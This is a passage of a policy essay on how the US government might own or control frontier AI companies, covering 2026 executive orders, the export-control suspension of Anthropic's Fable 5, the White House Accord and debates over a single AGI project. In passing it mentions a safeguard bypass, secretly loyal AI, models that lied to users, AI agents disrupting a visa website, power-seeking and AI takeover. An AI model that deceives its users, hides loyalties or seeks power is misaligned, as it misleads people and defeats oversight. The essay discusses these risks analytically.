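The most common objection is that a government cannot fairly regulate an industry in which it owns some of the companies. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, made this point to CBS News. In Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, he adds that the government buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and can also sue or subsidise them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears that nationalisation would speed up the merging of corporate and state power.

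Supporters can reply that an independent commission would keep the shares out of the president's control, or that the government could accept non-voting shares. Either arrangement would reduce political interference in the boardroom, but the government would still have a financial interest in the company's success. The government's stake in Intel had quintupled in value to about $50 billion by June 2026, according to Reuters columnist Mike Dolan. Officials who regulate chipmakers now know that a rule that hurts Intel could cost the Treasury billions.

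Public ownership could also lead to favouritism in contracts. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks who would win a Pentagon contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. The Sanders plan would partly avoid this problem, because its fund would own half of every large AI company and have little reason to prefer one of them. The fund would still have a reason to protect them all from newcomers too small to pay the tax. Rivals with the same half-owner might also compete less. The bill bans coordination, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the fund's directors must pursue the same goals.

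Critics also fear bailouts. Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Quartz that governments tend to give more support once they have put money into a company. Sanders replies that the public would pay nothing for its shares and so could lose nothing. His bill also bars the fund from rescuing an AI company, though Congress could still do so with other money. Congress might face pressure to step in if millions of households had come to rely on the yearly payment.

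Norway and Alaska are the usual models for such a fund, but DeHaven points out that both built theirs from resources they already owned or controlled. Yearly payments can also vary widely, as in Alaska, where residents received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Government holdings in companies such as Volkswagen and Renault are closer precedents, and Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, credit them with limiting the movement of jobs abroad. China's government is a far larger shareholder, and India may take a stake in Sarvam AI. However, judging whether a new model is safe is harder for a public shareholder than keeping a factory open.

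The democratic case would be stronger with good evidence that voters want public ownership. Lichtenberg mentions polls showing growing unease about AI among Trump's supporters, and most respondents in the September poll described earlier wanted an immediate halt to superintelligence. People who feel this way might welcome a public veto over the companies, but they might equally object to a yearly payment that grows only if the AI industry does.

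Wilkins and Tucker favour public stakes but complain that the Trump administration acquired its stakes with little or no public debate. DeHaven objects that Congress never approved them, though it authorised the 2008 bank rescues. He says an executive order cannot create a sovereign wealth fund. A Senate defence bill would authorise the purchase of some stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. It would also require the Pentagon to show the congressional defence committees the full terms of its past investments. Democrats will control Congress in 2027, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes.

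## The case that governments will control AI companies without owning them

Even if the US government cannot get a law through Congress to buy AI companies, it may still be able to direct them. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who research AI governance, predicted in 2024 that it would gradually gain control of the leading developers by combining many separate measures. They called this process soft nationalisation and did not recommend it. They complained that people working on AI safety had no realistic picture of what the government would do. They considered Aschenbrenner's single project possible, but not the most likely outcome.

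### Why Washington might not need to own anything

Cheng and Katzke thought officials would see a takeover as a threat to America's lead, because it would remove the competition that had helped to create that lead. It would also go against a preference for private business over state management that had grown in Washington since the 1980s. The companies' size was another obstacle, as Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion. Shareholders and their lawyers would resist even an attempt to take only the AI laboratories, because the companies had built their long-term plans around those laboratories' models. Specialist developers have since become very expensive too, and OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost about $1.8 trillion at their 2026 valuations.

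A sufficiently frightened government might accept all these drawbacks, but the stronger part of the argument is that it probably wouldn't have to. National security officials want fairly specific things, such as keeping the best models away from China and having them available for military use, and a narrower measure can achieve each of these. Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of such measures, which they call policy levers. Each set ranges from close to ordinary regulation to close to state ownership, as these six examples show.

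| What the lever affects | Mild version | Stronger version | Most severe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Regular data on use and incidents | Inspections and early access to models | Permanent government liaisons inside the company |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Government approval before a large run | A ban on runs above a set size |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | Government approval of major contracts | A government agency as the only distributor |
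| Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | Caps on what one project may use | State ownership of the main clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Limits on foreign travel | Government assignment of researchers to jobs |
| Shares | A minority stake | A golden share or a majority stake | Purchase of the whole company |

The levers accumulate because officials respond to each new fear with several at once. In one of the pair's hypothetical scenarios, American spies learn in 2029 that China has built swarms of autonomous drones. The US government then pays developers to build military AI, requires clearances for key researchers, restricts exports of research, puts its own people on company boards and introduces permits for advanced chips. Shareholders still own every company, but managers need official consent for much of what they do. The government buys a company outright only in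 a scenario set in 2035, when a biotech start-up stumbles on a way to design extremely lethal viruses. Even then, it buys only that start-up and controls everyone else by banning research into the technique nationwide, requiring licences for related research and limiting what private companies may do with AI models for biology.

One early reader objected that government contracts and light oversight should not be called soft nationalisation, and the two researchers agreed. A fair test of their prediction is therefore whether officials gain one of the six control rights that the company would otherwise have kept.

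Another reader thought the obstacles to a full takeover would shrink once the government became very worried about superintelligence, because officials who believed it was coming would find the money and the legal arguments. The researchers replied that politicians might need three to five years to become that worried, and would probably use some of the less drastic forms of control in the meantime. Whether the government went further would probably depend on how well those worked. This reply assumes that AI will advance slowly enough to give the government that time.

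### From visibility to takeover

In June 2026 The Cairo Review listed similar measures in their expected order. In the first stage, visibility, officials use mandatory reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters to find out what developers are building. In the second, conditional permission, the government gets a say over some training runs and releases, who may use the riskiest capabilities, and whether a developer may publish its model weights. In the third, operational integration, developers run classified projects and come to depend on defence money, while the government directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and electricity. Takeover becomes a serious option only if the government is disappointed with these stages or a crisis occurs.

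The essay predicts that the United States will stop short of taking over AI developers, which will instead come to resemble defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and a duty to serve the government first in an emergency. This would avoid the disputes over compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution that a seizure would cause.

Four events could push Washington towards integration or beyond it. A model might cross a widely recognised danger threshold, such as being able to find unknown software flaws or make biological weapons much easier to build. Officials might learn of a major training run too late to assess it. The armed forces might rely so heavily on frontier models that they demand guaranteed access and the power to override the developer. Or a shock might come from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

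The Cairo Review considers Mythos an early version of the danger threshold. Anthropic initially gave the model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that calls a model too dangerous for general release has already accepted the main premise of state control. This is slightly overstated, because Anthropic accepted that somebody must decide who gets such a model but could still believe that its own staff would decide better than officials. It would struggle, though, to argue that the decision is none of the government's business.

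### Access by agreement

Events in the United States in 2026 allow a partial test of both predictions. The mildest measure was voluntary testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Google, Microsoft and xAI later joined. The Commerce Department posted a web page about the new members but soon took it down, which The Cairo Review attributes to the sensitivity of the subject.

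The companies gave the government access through these agreements, though no law required them to. This was a weaker arrangement than Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers to report their test results until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The government's means of control can therefore shrink as well as grow, since a new president can quickly revoke a predecessor's order.

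But on 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some of its tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked. Less than a year and a half after coming to office opposed to AI regulation, his administration wanted the government to get an early look at new models again. That supports Cheng and Katzke's claim that security worries create pressure for control whoever is in power.

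Under the order, several agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA director then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the developer and the government can choose together. The public may not get the model until well after this limited release. An earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, had allowed 90 days, Tom's Hardware reported.

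The order gives the government access and a small say in release decisions, again without compelling developers. Under one clause, this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme could fail if major developers decline to take part, the NSA's definition covers too few models, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money, so it is unclear who would pay for the work.

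According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the order is voluntary in form but creates a lasting system, with secret benchmarks and a review period that the government manages. A later president or Congress could make participation compulsory without building a system from scratch.

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of advanced AI by the military and intelligence agencies. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that the memorandum also directed agencies to help protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. The Congressional Research Service adds that agencies must make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", and must ensure that whatever they adopt is controllable and complies with the law and government policy. This would increase access and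 give the government more say over permitted uses, the right at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But the memorandum binds the agencies, not developers, who can still refuse to sell.

By then many people thought the president had gone as far as the law allowed. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software security company Black Duck, who called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". He could find no obvious basis in existing security laws for making a company submit a model, but within days the government used existing law to do something more drastic.

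### The 18-day restriction on Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its national security export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

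Export controls normally stop goods and knowledge from leaving the country, but American rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The letter therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, but not American users. However, the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. To comply, it had to switch off both models for everyone.

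The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way round the model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work, and that applying this standard to everyone would practically stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic, the source of this account, has a large commercial interest in the outcome, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger was serious.

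Before the launch, Anthropic had also worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, and together they spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had cooperated voluntarily but still lost the use of its product. Testing had given officials access but no power to block the product, so they used export law to block it.

The restriction lasted 18 days. In its last week, the authorities let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic accepted security commitments. These included finding and dealing with security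 risks before officials had to ask, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The department reserved the right to bring back licensing if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026).

This is the clearest case of control without ownership in 2026. For 18 days the government controlled the release of a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and decided who could use it, including which of the company's own staff could work with it. Anthropic treated the directive as legally binding without waiting for a judge to confirm it. The June order had created no new licensing system, but it left every agency's existing legal authority intact, so the government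 still had this power.

Export controls may work less well next time. They apply to foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified nationality in advance could keep serving Americans under a similar restriction. It would still lose its foreign customers and the work of its foreign researchers, which might be enough to make it negotiate.

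The Cairo Review inferred from the dispute that soft nationalisation would advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. It expected the dispute to strengthen demands for clearer powers and a formal review process. Anthropic accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Congress had not created such a process by early December.

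### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with Trump. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mainly about measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it left room for future regulation. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but no law backs them.

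The Accord gave the government no control rights. Auditors gain some access to the companies, but they are not government officials, and Trump has described the whole approach as self-policing. The Accord fits the soft-nationalisation prediction only if the government later enforces what the companies promised.

That job may fall to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The members report to Trump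 and his chief of staff. They are to coordinate federal AI work so that America keeps its lead, and to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.

The Force has 120 days to give the president its recommendations for overseeing AI, so they are due around 1 February 2027. It has not yet transferred any control rights, and its charter does not require developers to do anything. Clayton has nevertheless described a more forceful role. MeriTalk reported that on 17 October he said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat" and that the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting.

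Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. He said officials had immediately told the company to help those affected, repair their systems and prevent a repeat. He cited no law for that instruction, but a company whose software had just interfered with a government website could hardly refuse. The case is also a small example of lost visibility, one of the Cairo Review's four triggers, and he proposed a reporting rule in response. He also said he did not want to hold developers back.

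The Justice Department has set up a task force as the main point of contact with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and advise on legislation. Prosecutors do have legal force, but they generally act after a company has done something wrong. They cannot order a developer to delay its next model, though the risk of prosecution might make its managers more cautious.

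These events do not follow the order predicted in the Cairo Review. Its first stage is mostly mandatory reporting, which was still a proposal in December. Yet Claude was already running on classified systems at the start of the year, a form of operational integration, and the Fable directive was an unusually harsh form of conditional permission. The stages work better as a list of the kinds of control a government can acquire than as a timetable. A government might acquire the later kinds first because they are easier to get. The Pentagon can sign a contract and the Commerce Department can send a letter, but permanently requiring every developer to report probably needs Congress.

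### Nationalisation in draft legislation

Two Senate proposals mention nationalisation, but neither would carry it out. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and to consider nationalisation as one of them. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn similarly refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which The Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

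Neither proposal has become law, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, like Sanders's bill on public ownership, will lapse in January unless it passes first. The testing requirement in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would change more in practice than the passage on nationalisation. Companies would be legally required to give the access they now grant voluntarily, while the nationalisation passage would only produce a plan for Congress.

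Other bills and drafts circulating in Congress would mostly add milder levers from Cheng and Katzke's list. The Associated Press describes proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let some companies stop their own systems. Bernie Sanders has gone much further with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Members have not agreed on what a final law should include or whether it should override state rules. The incoming Democratic majority wants more safeguards, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

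Neither essay gives a probability of a takeover. According to the Cairo Review, the United States is not close to one. Cheng and Katzke thought nobody could yet predict the outcome with confidence. Even a forecast of formal nationalisation would miss most of what they describe, because it would count only state acquisition of a developer and so leave out the Fable directive.

### Whether voluntary arrangements amount to control

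Sceptics can fairly say that much of what happened in 2026 was not control, because a company that may refuse a request still makes the decision itself. The Accord might even have helped the companies more than the government, by giving them a president's approval to police themselves when 64 percent of Americans in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast". Senator Elizabeth Warren made a related complaint in December, when she called Nvidia, one of the signatories, an example of why technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves.

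Much depends on what a refusal would cost. The last column below is a judgement, since few developers have openly refused anything.

| Measure | What the government gained | Could a developer lawfully refuse? | Likely cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Access | Yes | Small |
| June executive order | Access and a say in choosing early users | Yes | Distrust from agencies that buy AI and control its export |
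| Fable 5 directive | Decisions on release, access and foreign staff | Not without challenging the directive | Legal penalties |
| White House Accord | No control right | Yes | Embarrassment, and perhaps stricter laws |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing yet | It has imposed no duties | Depends on its recommendations |

The Fable directive probably made it riskier to refuse the others. Every developer saw the government take a leading model off the market on a Friday evening without giving written reasons. If a company now declines to give officials 30 days with a new model before launch, they may first assess it after launch, when they could use the same export powers against it. This could explain why several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access, even though the order makes it optional. Developers also need official help with chips, electricity, permits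 and foreign sales, as The Cairo Review points out, so an agency can put pressure on a company by withholding that help, without invoking AI rules.

But the companies have leverage too. A government that relies on their models for intelligence and military work would harm itself by shutting them down for long. It also needs people who can understand what the companies show it. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work under the June order and what resources they would have. Officials who receive a model for 30 days won't gain much influence if they cannot evaluate it properly.

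The objection therefore succeeds against the Accord and, for now, against the Super Intelligence Force. It is weaker against the June order, because the government requesting access has now shown it can stop a release, and it fails against the Fable directive. In 2026, Washington mostly gained the ability to look at models and to stop them. None of the five measures gave it custody of a developer's weights or let it tell a research team what to build next.

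## The case for private, competing AI companies

The US government's measures in 2026 left several private companies competing to build frontier AI. Some researchers who study AI catastrophes want that competition to continue because they fear how much power a single project would hold. Free-market writers agree because they generally distrust state ownership, and most of their arguments would apply even if superintelligence were never built.

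The most careful version of this case is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. They describe the note as rough, and they updated it in March 2025. They ask what would change if the West merged all its AGI projects or closed all but the leading one. By the West they mostly mean the United States, since Google DeepMind has most of its data centres there.

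In a comment on the copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* posted to the online forum LessWrong, Davidson defined a centralised system as one in which only one project does pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Several companies that need a licence for each large training run would therefore still count as several projects. One critic thought rules that strict amounted to centralisation, because one authority would decide who could train what. Davidson's definition is more useful for analysing power, because a licensing office that can forbid models still has no model of its own.

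### Racing

American AI developers racing to get ahead of one another may neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to help less than it first appears, because teams inside one project can also race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety by giving companies reason to scrutinise their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want and can recognise them. Hadshar and Davidson do not know whether these benefits outweigh the pressure to rush.

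The effect on the race with China is even harder to predict. A country with a long lead can afford to slow down later, when AI first becomes dangerous, so faster American progress now could mean less racing then. Pooling all American computing power might lengthen the lead. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or even blockading Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And a government that had created it to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, even with a long lead.

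Some readers thought the note underrated how much a merger would slow the work. On LessWrong, John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, called a massive slowdown the most important consideration. The main example was nuclear fusion. Many groups worked on it in the 1960s and learned quickly, but supporters of one large reactor design, the tokamak, then won most of the government money, and progress became very slow. Another reader replied that fusion had lacked the necessary magnets, materials and electronics, so funding was probably concentrated because fusion was hard, rather than the reverse. The Manhattan Project doesn't settle the question either, because hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it began.

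One argument for competition is that AI progress depends on thousands of small management decisions, such as whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix failed training runs. A badly run organisation with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-run one. When several companies compete, the best-managed one can pull ahead, whereas a single national project depends on the managers the government appoints.

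Hadshar and Davidson listed bureaucracy as one way a merger might shrink the lead over China, but slower progress would also give researchers more time to make AI safe. One of them accepted this in reply, but objected that bureaucracy also slows safety work and makes everyone less competent. People who mainly fear China should therefore see a large slowdown as a drawback of merging, while those who mainly fear the technology may see it as a benefit.

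### Concentration of power

One way a merger would concentrate power, according to Hadshar and Davidson, is by removing rivals who have both the skill to detect abuse and a commercial motive to expose it. If a project's leaders secretly trained its AI to favour their own interests (a "secret loyalty"), outsiders without a comparable model or staff would struggle to find the flaw. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that fierce competition might also give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would have caught the problem.

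With a sole developer, everyone else would also have less access to advanced AI. Companies with competitors must sell better products to more people, sooner and at lower prices, but a sole developer could keep its best system to itself. One LessWrong reader expected a monopolist to sell anyway, because it could charge so much. The reply was that it could sell weaker models at a large mark-up and use the strongest to entrench its position. Another critic thought people could wait a few years for the technology to spread. Hadshar and Davidson are more worried about what those with access could do in the meantime to those without it.

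The remaining mechanism is closer integration with the government. There is only one president, and officials have limited time, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely each will work with the White House. The project would gain state resources unrelated to AI, and neither side would remain independent enough to restrain the other. The two researchers think all three effects would make a coup easier.

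Careful design could limit the damage from a single project. The project could let many companies adapt its model and compete to sell access. Rules could require it to publish its risk analyses and bar it from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules less reliable than real rivals, because a government can repeal them, whereas a company with rivals loses customers if it stops selling good products. They also had seen no convincing explanation of what would make a project obey its checks once it had become enormously powerful.

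One proposal in the LessWrong discussion would limit the central project to pre-training and safety tests, and leave more than five companies to finish the model and sell it. Customers would still benefit from competition. But only the central project would have the newest model before its release, so the companies could not easily check what the project was doing with it.

### Information security

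A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money for defence, and access to the government's best protection. All else being equal, Hadshar and Davidson expect its weights to be harder to steal. But such a valuable target might attract earlier and more serious attacks, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller companies combined. The government could also secure several companies, or order them to secure themselves. The two researchers therefore think a merger would help more against weaker attackers than against China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal the weights after a merger.

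A critic on LessWrong illustrated the opposite view with invented numbers. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing a single project's model, but only a 33 percent chance against each of three companies, the chance of at least one theft is higher with three companies, at 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent. Each company would have to cut its risk to about 21 percent to match the single project. The calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent and that the companies' models are equally worth stealing.

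The assumption that the companies' models are equally capable creates a difficulty for supporters of competition. If the weakest company is far behind, the theft of its model matters less, but that company also does little to balance the leader's power. A model good enough to help a company restrain its rivals is also worth stealing. One reply in the note's defence was that each company only needs to be secure enough, and that the government could probably bring two to five of them up to level four, and perhaps level five, on a commonly used five-level scale of AI security.

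### Forethought's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad", and caution against being very confident that it would be good. They tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They doubt that the benefits would outweigh this harm, since China would probably speed up, regulation could limit racing at home, and the government could protect several companies from theft.

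They list what could prove them wrong. It might be possible to secure one project but not several. Regulation might fail to stop a reckless race between companies. China might lack the chips to speed up. Someone might also design a single project that sells its services widely and would be hard to use for a coup.

Their guess also depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do. As one LessWrong reader observed, it matters which people hold power only if people still control the AI. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely will care mostly about whether the first very powerful system is safe. The reply was that even then a merger might make things worse by intensifying the race with China.

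### The free-market objections

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is much more certain. In his June 2026 essay *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, he rejects both full nationalisation and small government stakes. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

He argues that markets help **innovation** because they let many people try, and nobody knows in advance which designs or companies will succeed. A few years ago, the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. If the state owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and they would tend to protect what already existed.

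Thierer's argument about **favouritism** draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board in the late 1970s. The board controlled American airlines' routes and fares. Kahn had argued that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies it relies on. He found the problem so entrenched at the board that he helped to abolish the agency. Thierer expects AI companies to put their effort into pleasing officials, as the airlines did. This is good evidence about close regulation of prices and entry, but weaker evidence about government ownership, because the airlines were private.

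Thierer also argues that America leads in AI because of private investment and experimentation, and would lose its advantage by copying authoritarian governments. But Aschenbrenner believes that pooling talent and chips would lengthen the lead. Both views rest mainly on analogies with other technologies, and people disagree about what the history of one of them, fusion, shows.

Thierer's last objection concerns **freedom of speech**. People increasingly use AI to find and judge information, so a government that could influence a model's answers could also influence what they believe. His example is Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. But the state did not own those broadcasters, and Carr's power came from licensing. Keeping AI companies private would therefore not protect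 speech if officials could punish a particular company through a licence. Thierer's preference for general rules partly addresses this. The International Center for Law and Economics' *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table* adds that a state shareholding would pass the same influence to every future administration, whatever the intentions of the one that bought it.

The free-market case is strongest where it describes how governments have used partial stakes. According to Thierer, the Trump administration used its special rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A follow-up essay published by the R Street Institute in July gives three European examples. In one, the French government spent about $1.3 billion in 2015 to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault temporarily from 15 to almost 20 percent. It wanted to block a proposal from Renault's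 board to keep one vote per share, because a French law would double the state's votes if the proposal failed. A government that seems to be a passive investor can therefore become an active one. But the French government could not have done this with non-voting shares or on terms like Intel's.

The essay's other two examples, Airbus and Deutsche Telekom, are weaker. When production problems delayed the Airbus A380 by more than two years, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country would lose jobs. But European governments had founded Airbus because private markets had produced no challenger to Boeing, and Airbus became one. The essay attributes Germany's slow broadband to the state's shares in Deutsche Telekom and contrasts it with Scandinavia's better broadband. But the Norwegian and Swedish governments also held large stakes in their main telecoms companies,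 so state ownership cannot be the whole explanation.

### David Sacks and "central government AI"

David Sacks objects to nationalised AI because it could give the government political control of information, even if the government ran AI efficiently. He chaired the president's science and technology council in June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit System' from AI Nationalization*. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, quotes his prediction that AI "will curate reality". Sacks warned of a system that could rewrite history, conduct mass surveillance and give benefits only to people who behaved as officials wanted. He argued that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency should fear a central government AI even more.

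Sacks understood why Bernie Sanders's plan appealed to people. According to NewsX's *AI will curate reality*, he blamed the heads of the AI companies for repeatedly predicting mass unemployment, a prediction he said he did not believe. He joked that he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax" on them.

Sacks doesn't explain how owning half the shares in a company would lead to a Chinese-style system of social control. Under Sanders's bill, the commission holding the shares would not run welfare or policing. His fear fits a government-run project better, because the government would then both direct the AI and administer welfare.

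Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans offers some support for his view, since a state laboratory would have found it much harder to refuse. But a government that can choose between several suppliers may hire a more willing one, so competition protects citizens from such surveillance only if every capable company refuses.

### When competition rewards cutting corners

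One critic on LessWrong thought Hadshar and Davidson had overlooked a danger that would exist even if nobody rushed. Building an AGI, he suggested, is like drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and unsafe AIs. If one unsafe AI can do more damage than several safe ones can prevent, the world should build as few as possible. If each project carries an independent 5 percent risk of disaster, the risk that at least one of five projects will fail is about 23 percent.

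Davidson answered that one good project might also make the others safer. It could find a reliable way to make AI safe, or produce strong evidence that ordinary training methods lead AI to seek power, which might persuade every developer and regulator to be more careful. More projects mean more chances of this happening. The critic doubted that companies would share valuable discoveries with competitors, and said he had not seen them competing to be safer in the previous year. He conceded that evidence of power-seeking could matter more than he had thought.

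Customers did not apply much pressure either. After OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the critic noted that he and others were switching to highly capable models that blatantly lied to them. Someone defending the note accepted this as modest evidence against relying on consumers. They also reported growing worry about racing, and judged that two projects were probably better than either one or six. If that is right, the United States may already have too many frontier developers, and a few mergers could make it safer, but merging them all would not.

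The 1,300 employees who asked their industry to "pace the frontier" in 2026 evidently did not think competition alone would slow it down. Companies can respond without merging by accepting common safety rules. Thierer could support rules that bind every developer equally, and Hadshar and Davidson suggest going further by requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable model.

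### Private power and public power

A handful of private companies could also hold too much power. *National Security Case for AI* (2024), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, proposes "public AI", in which the government owns and runs parts of the technology, such as cloud computing, and regulates private providers much as it regulates utilities. The paper rejects the idea that America must depend on its leading companies and avoid restraining them to beat China. A state laboratory competing with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would not be centralisation in Davidson's sense, so someone could accept his argument and still want the state to build frontier models.

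The main reason to think a public monopoly would be more dangerous than a private one is that a government already has soldiers, prisons and the power to tax, which an AI company lacks. On the other side, Aschenbrenner argues that courts and elections have long restrained governments. The comparison also changes with the number of companies, as the table shows by applying Hadshar and Davidson's three mechanisms to four arrangements. The entries are judgements rather than findings.

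| Arrangement | Rivals able to expose abuse | Access for everyone else | Separation from the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government-run project | None at the frontier | Whatever the government allows | Very little |
| One dominant private company | Only weaker ones | The company can charge monopoly prices or withhold its best models | Some, unless it depends on state contracts |
| Several companies that depend on the state | Yes, but they may fear retaliation | Wide, unless officials restrict releases | Little |
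| Several independent companies | Yes | Widest | Most |

A private race could also end in a monopoly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could effectively become a world government. Rivals a few months behind would then be too late to restrain it. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which deliberately presents only the worries about a single project, admits that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

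### Whether several companies can stay independent

Supporters of private competition must show that several frontier companies can remain independent of one another and of the state. Each generation of models costs more to train, which makes it harder for companies to stay independent of one another. Hadshar and Davidson reply that there is room for two projects whenever revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. If training costs $100 billion and the whole market is worth $250 billion, two companies can share the market equally and each make $25 billion. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies. But companies that compete for customers may still rely on the same suppliers, such as Nvidia.

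The leading company also must not get too far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight of how it trains and uses its AI, and a duty to offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best. It might also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. Only a government could impose such terms on an unwilling company. Competition may therefore need a state strong enough to restrain the leading developer, but such a state can also make developers obey it for other reasons.

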